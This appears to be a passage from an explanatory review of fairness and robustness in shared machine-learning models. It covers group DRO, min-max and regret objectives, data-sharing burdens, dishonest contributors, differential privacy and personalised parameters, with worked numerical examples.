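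In *Group Distributionally Robust Machine Learning under Group Level Distributional Uncertainty* (2025), group DRO raised worst-group accuracy from 8% to 56% and average accuracy from 55% to 70%. A new method that allows for uncertainty about each group's data reached 61% and 71%. Both measures can rise when test data differ from training data, because standard training minimises average error over the training distribution rather than the test distribution.

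The loss of accuracy can also depend more on the choice of model than on the fairness requirement. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) reports an attempt to give groups favourable decisions equally often. On one dataset, three types of model each reduced the gap between groups by 96 to 97%. Accuracy fell by 15.9 points with gradient boosting, 14.8 with logistic regression and 1.0 with a random forest. These figures are for equal rates of favourable decisions, not worst-group accuracy, and part of the loss came from a change in the decision objective.

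*Tradeoffs are Domain Dependent* (2026) explains that some loss of accuracy is inevitable if the aim is equal errors and nobody can improve the model for the worst-off group. Developers can then close the gap only by making the model worse for better-off groups, which a min-max objective does not require. The paper also cites studies in which collecting more data or correcting biased data improved both accuracy and fairness. PAFO similarly helped users with minority tastes without a meaningful loss for the majority.

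In many of these benchmarks, the groups agree on the right answer. A bird's species, for instance, does not depend on who is looking at the photograph. The formula predicts little conflict in such cases, so a small loss in average accuracy there is weak evidence of how large the loss would be when users want opposite answers and the model cannot distinguish between them.

### Users whom no model can predict well

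Suppose one of 100 users chooses so inconsistently that no model can predict their choices with an error below 30%. The other 99 have errors of 10%, which more data could halve. If developers use the exponential weight update with η = 1, the inconsistent user's weight grows by 22% per round relative to each of the others. After 40 rounds, this user supplies 97% of the new examples, although those examples cannot lower the user's error any further.

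Agarwal and Zhang give a small example of the same problem, in which a model must use one estimate for two users. The steady user's value is always 0.1, while the noisy user's is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The model can output only 0.3 or 0.6, and the loss is the squared distance between its output and the user's value.

| Answer | Steady user's loss | Noisy user's loss | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
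| 0.3 | 0.04 | 0.29 | 0.03 |
| 0.6 | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.21 |

The min-max objective selects 0.6, which lowers the noisy user's loss by 0.03 but raises the steady user's by 0.21. Minimising the largest regret selects 0.3.

*Efficient Stochastic Approximation of Minimax Excess Risk Optimization* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2023) estimates each user's lowest reachable error by training a separate model for each user alongside the shared one and comparing the two on the same new examples. In its simplest form, the method uses T examples per user to train the separate models, T to measure their losses and T to train the shared model. For convex losses, the paper proves that the total number of examples grows with the number of users and the required precision at nearly the best possible rate for min-max training.

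These estimates, like others of their kind, can make users with little data seem harder to predict than they are. They are most useful when everyone must have the same model, because otherwise developers can give each user a separate model once that model is accurate.

Regret can also lead to a worse choice. Agarwal and Zhang describe a case like this one, with three models and two users:

| | Ana's error | Ben's error | Largest regret |
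|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 0% | 100% | 60 points |
| Model 2 | 50% | 90% | 50 points |
| Model 3 | 51% | 40% | 51 points |

Minimising the largest regret selects model 2, although model 3 would lower Ben's error by 50 points and raise Ana's by only one. Ana's regret is high under models 2 and 3 because model 1 is perfect for her, but model 1 is always wrong for Ben. The min-max objective selects model 3, which Agarwal and Zhang say is arguably the right choice.

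Capping the weights does not require knowing anyone's lowest reachable error. A tail average over the worst 10% of 100 users gives no user more than 10% of the weight. Cousins describes another option, a weighted sum of the average and the worst case. If the average counts for 80% and the worst case for 20%, the inconsistent user gets 20.8% of the weight. But a cap also limits help for users who would benefit from more data, and several inconsistent users can fill the tail together.

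A fixed error limit works only if the model can reach it. Diana and colleagues use an algorithm for such limits that increases a group's extra weight while its error is above the limit and reduces it while the error is below. The inconsistent user would lose the extra weight under a 32% limit once the model had learned what it could, but under a 25% limit the weight would keep growing for as long as training continued.

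### The burden of supplying data

In the example with 1,024 users, adaptive sampling took about 50 times as much data from one person as from the average user. People may refuse such an arrangement.

In *One for One, or All for All* (2021), Phillips, Shao and colleagues proposed two conditions for a lasting arrangement among people who each want to meet a learning target while supplying as few examples as possible. An arrangement is stable if nobody could supply less and still meet their target, given what the others supply. It is envy-free if nobody would want to swap burdens with anyone else.

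Suppose that Ana, Ben and Cara each need 100 useful examples. Each of Ana's examples is worth half an example to Ben, and vice versa. Cara's examples are useless to the other two, and theirs are useless to her. If Ana and Ben supply 67 examples each and Cara supplies 100, the arrangement is stable and envy-free. Cara supplies about 50% more than each of the others, but with only 67 she would miss her target. Envy-freeness therefore allows atypical users to be asked for more examples than others if they need those examples themselves.

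The arrangement that needs the least data may not be stable. Suppose Dan and ten other users each need 100 examples. Each of Dan's examples is worth 0.8 of an example to each of the others, while their data help only themselves. The smallest total that serves everyone is 125 examples, all from Dan, but he has no reason to supply more than 100. If he stops there, the other ten must supply 20 each, and the total rises to 300. Paying Dan for 25 more examples could be much cheaper than collecting 200 from the others.

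Some users may gain nothing from sharing. In an example from *Collaboration Equilibrium in Federated Learning* (2021), the participant with the most data cannot benefit from anyone else's, so it trains alone. The participant with the next most data could have benefited only from the one who left, so it leaves too, and this continues until nobody shares. *Unravelling in Collaborative Learning* (2024) models participants who pay for each example and can leave to train alone. The organiser maximises total welfare among arrangements that leave nobody worse off than they would be alone.

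### How unequal errors can become

Users who stay in a shared project can still get very different errors. *Fairness in model-sharing games* (Donahue and Kleinberg, 2023) considers two standards for these differences. Egalitarian fairness limits the ratio between any two users' errors, which makes sense if some users, such as a poor hospital, have little data through no fault of their own. Proportional fairness rewards users for the effort of contributing data. If it holds exactly, a user who supplies twice as much data as another gets half the error.

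In their model, each user estimates a personal average from noisy examples. Let μ be the average noise variance of an example and σ² the variance between users' true averages. If nobody has more than c × μ/σ² examples, no user's expected error is more than

2c + 1

times another's. This holds for a single shared model. It also holds for personal mixtures, in which each user combines everyone's estimates with the weights that minimise their own expected error. With μ = 10 and σ² = 1, a largest contribution of 20 examples gives c = 2 and a maximum ratio of 5. With 1,000 examples the maximum is 201, which offers almost no protection.

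The table applies their formulas to two users with these values of μ and σ². The user with less data has six examples, and each cell gives that user's expected error followed by the other user's.

| Larger user's examples | Each alone | One shared model | Personal mixtures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1.67 / 0.50 | 1.57 / 0.49 | 1.00 / 0.44 |
| 30 | 1.67 / 0.33 | 1.67 / 0.33 | 0.97 / 0.31 |
| 40 | 1.67 / 0.25 | 1.73 / 0.25 | 0.96 / 0.23 |

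When the larger user has 40 examples, the shared model gives the smaller user 6.9 times the larger user's error, slightly above the proportional limit of 6.7. Both users would then do better alone, although the larger user's gain is too small to show in the table. Donahue and Kleinberg prove that whenever a shared model gives a smaller user more than a proportional error, at least one user would do better by leaving. Personal mixtures never give smaller users more than a proportional error, and in this example they help both users in every row.

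These are expected errors, averaged over the values that each user's true average might take, so they do not limit the error for a user whose true average is far from everyone else's. The results therefore protect people with little data better than people with unusual data.

### Users who submit false labels

A user who submits random labels looks like the inconsistent user above and can receive most of the weight under min-max training. Using regret helps because no model predicts random labels well, but it does not help against a user who consistently follows a false rule. A separate model could learn that rule, so the shared model's regret for this user is high and training shifts towards the false labels.

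In *Do Outliers Ruin Collaboration?*, Qiao (2018) studied how well developers can protect honest users. There are k users and one correct rule, and up to z dishonest users can collude and submit any labels. The aim is an accurate classifier for every honest user.

If everyone must get the same classifier, a single dishonest user can make it impossible to guarantee accuracy for every honest user, even with unlimited data. Suppose only Ana and Ben ever encounter a certain input, and Ana always labels it "yes" while Ben always labels it "no". One of them is lying, but the data do not show which, so any shared classifier may fail the honest one. Developers can avoid this by giving each user a classifier that fits their own labels.

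For this case, Qiao adapts the release-and-repeat algorithm so that each round looks for a rule that fits all the data from at least 90% of the remaining users. Once dishonest users could make up more than a tenth of those remaining, the algorithm trains a separate classifier for each. If k is not much larger than the VC dimension d, the total amount of data is on the order of

z + ln k

times the amount for one user. For 1,000 users, this factor is about 17 with ten dishonest users and 107 with a hundred, leaving out constants. Separate training for everyone has a factor of 1,000.

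No algorithm can avoid the dependence on z, the number of dishonest users, in the worst case. In the proof, one atypical honest user has a complex pattern, while the other honest users see only a trivial input. Each dishonest user imitates the atypical user but takes labels from a different random rule. The developers cannot tell which of these z + 1 people is honest, so they have to train a classifier for each. Excluding everyone who looks odd would save data, but it would also exclude the atypical user whom the guarantee is meant to protect.

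The algorithm may also take far too long to run, because it searches through groups of users for a group whose data are consistent. Qiao conjectures that no fast algorithm can use much less data than separate training if the number of dishonest users grows with k. If only a few users are dishonest, trying every combination is feasible.

Honest mistakes are easier to handle. *Communication-Aware Collaborative Learning* (Blum, Heinecke and Reyzin, 2020) uses a bound in which a noise rate of r multiplies the number of training examples by 1/(1 − 2r)². This factor is 4 at a noise rate of 25% and 25 at 40%. The method requires developers to know each user's noise rate.

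### Privacy and rare patterns

User-level differential privacy limits how much anyone can learn about one user from a trained model. For every possible result of training, it requires

P(result with the user's data) ≤ e^κ × P(result without them) + δ

and the same with the two probabilities swapped. Smaller values of κ and δ give stronger privacy.

This limit applies to useful results too. Suppose a shared model has a 10% chance of learning a rare pattern without a certain user's data. With κ = 0.5 and a negligible δ, adding that data can raise the chance to at most 16.5%. If five users have the pattern, their combined data could multiply the chance by up to e^2.5, or about 12, so the limit no longer matters. Strong privacy therefore mainly hides patterns that only one or two people have, which are the ones the most atypical users need.

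Developers usually provide this privacy by limiting the size of each user's update, averaging the updates and adding random noise. The noise must be large enough to hide the most that any one user can change the average. With 1,000 equally weighted users, each has 0.1% of the weight. If min-max training could give one user 10% of the weight, the noise would have to be 100 times as large. A tail average over the worst 10% of users can give a user up to ten times the usual weight, so it would need ten times the noise.

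Personalisation can reduce the loss of accuracy caused by adding noise for privacy. *Personalization Improves Privacy Accuracy Tradeoffs in Federated Learning* (Bietti, Wei and colleagues, 2022) analyses models with shared parameters and personal ones kept on the user's device. Only updates to the shared parameters need noise. A user's data remain protected even if all other users pool their data and models, as long as the user does not reveal their own personal model.

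Developers can choose how much the system learns through each part. The bound that Bietti and colleagues prove has a statistical term, which falls as each user supplies more examples, and a privacy term, which does not. The privacy term falls as more users join, and it disappears if all learning is personal. Even if everyone wants the same model, shifting some learning to the personal part helps once the number of examples per user reaches about

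N(N − 1) σ² κ² / (D G² ln(1/δ))

N is the number of users, D the number of shared parameters, σ² the variance of the gradients and G their largest size. Ignoring constants, the threshold is about 72 examples for 1,000 users and 7,200 for 10,000 when κ = 1, δ = 10⁻⁶, D = 1,000 and σ = G. Larger services therefore have more reason to share, but stronger privacy makes personal learning more attractive.

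Adding personal parameters to a shared model helps atypical users who have plenty of data, because those parameters can learn what the shared ones cannot. It does little for an atypical user with only a few examples, because the shared parameters cannot reliably learn a pattern that nobody else has, and the personal parameters have too little data to learn it.

### Predicting preferences and acting on them

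Guaranteeing every user an accurate reward model does not mean that a system should act on all the preferences it predicts. People may choose flattering answers even though, on reflection, they would not want flattery. They may also prefer a false answer, or one that would help them hurt somebody else. Further training on preferences can also make the model worse at recognising unsafe answers.

Some researchers state such limits. Martinez and colleagues consider only problems with trustworthy training labels. Donahue and Kleinberg assume that a model with lower error would help, but add that a more explainable algorithm, or no machine learning at all, may sometimes be better.

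The difference between accuracy and benefit is small for speech recognition, since a person with dysarthria who dictates a letter usually wants exactly the words they said. It is larger for a chat assistant, where developers also have to consider what users would want on reflection and how a response affects other people. Accurate predictions still help, because developers cannot weigh a preference that their model has predicted wrongly. But their reasons for overriding a preference should apply to common tastes as well as rare ones, since a preference is not harmful just because it is unusual.
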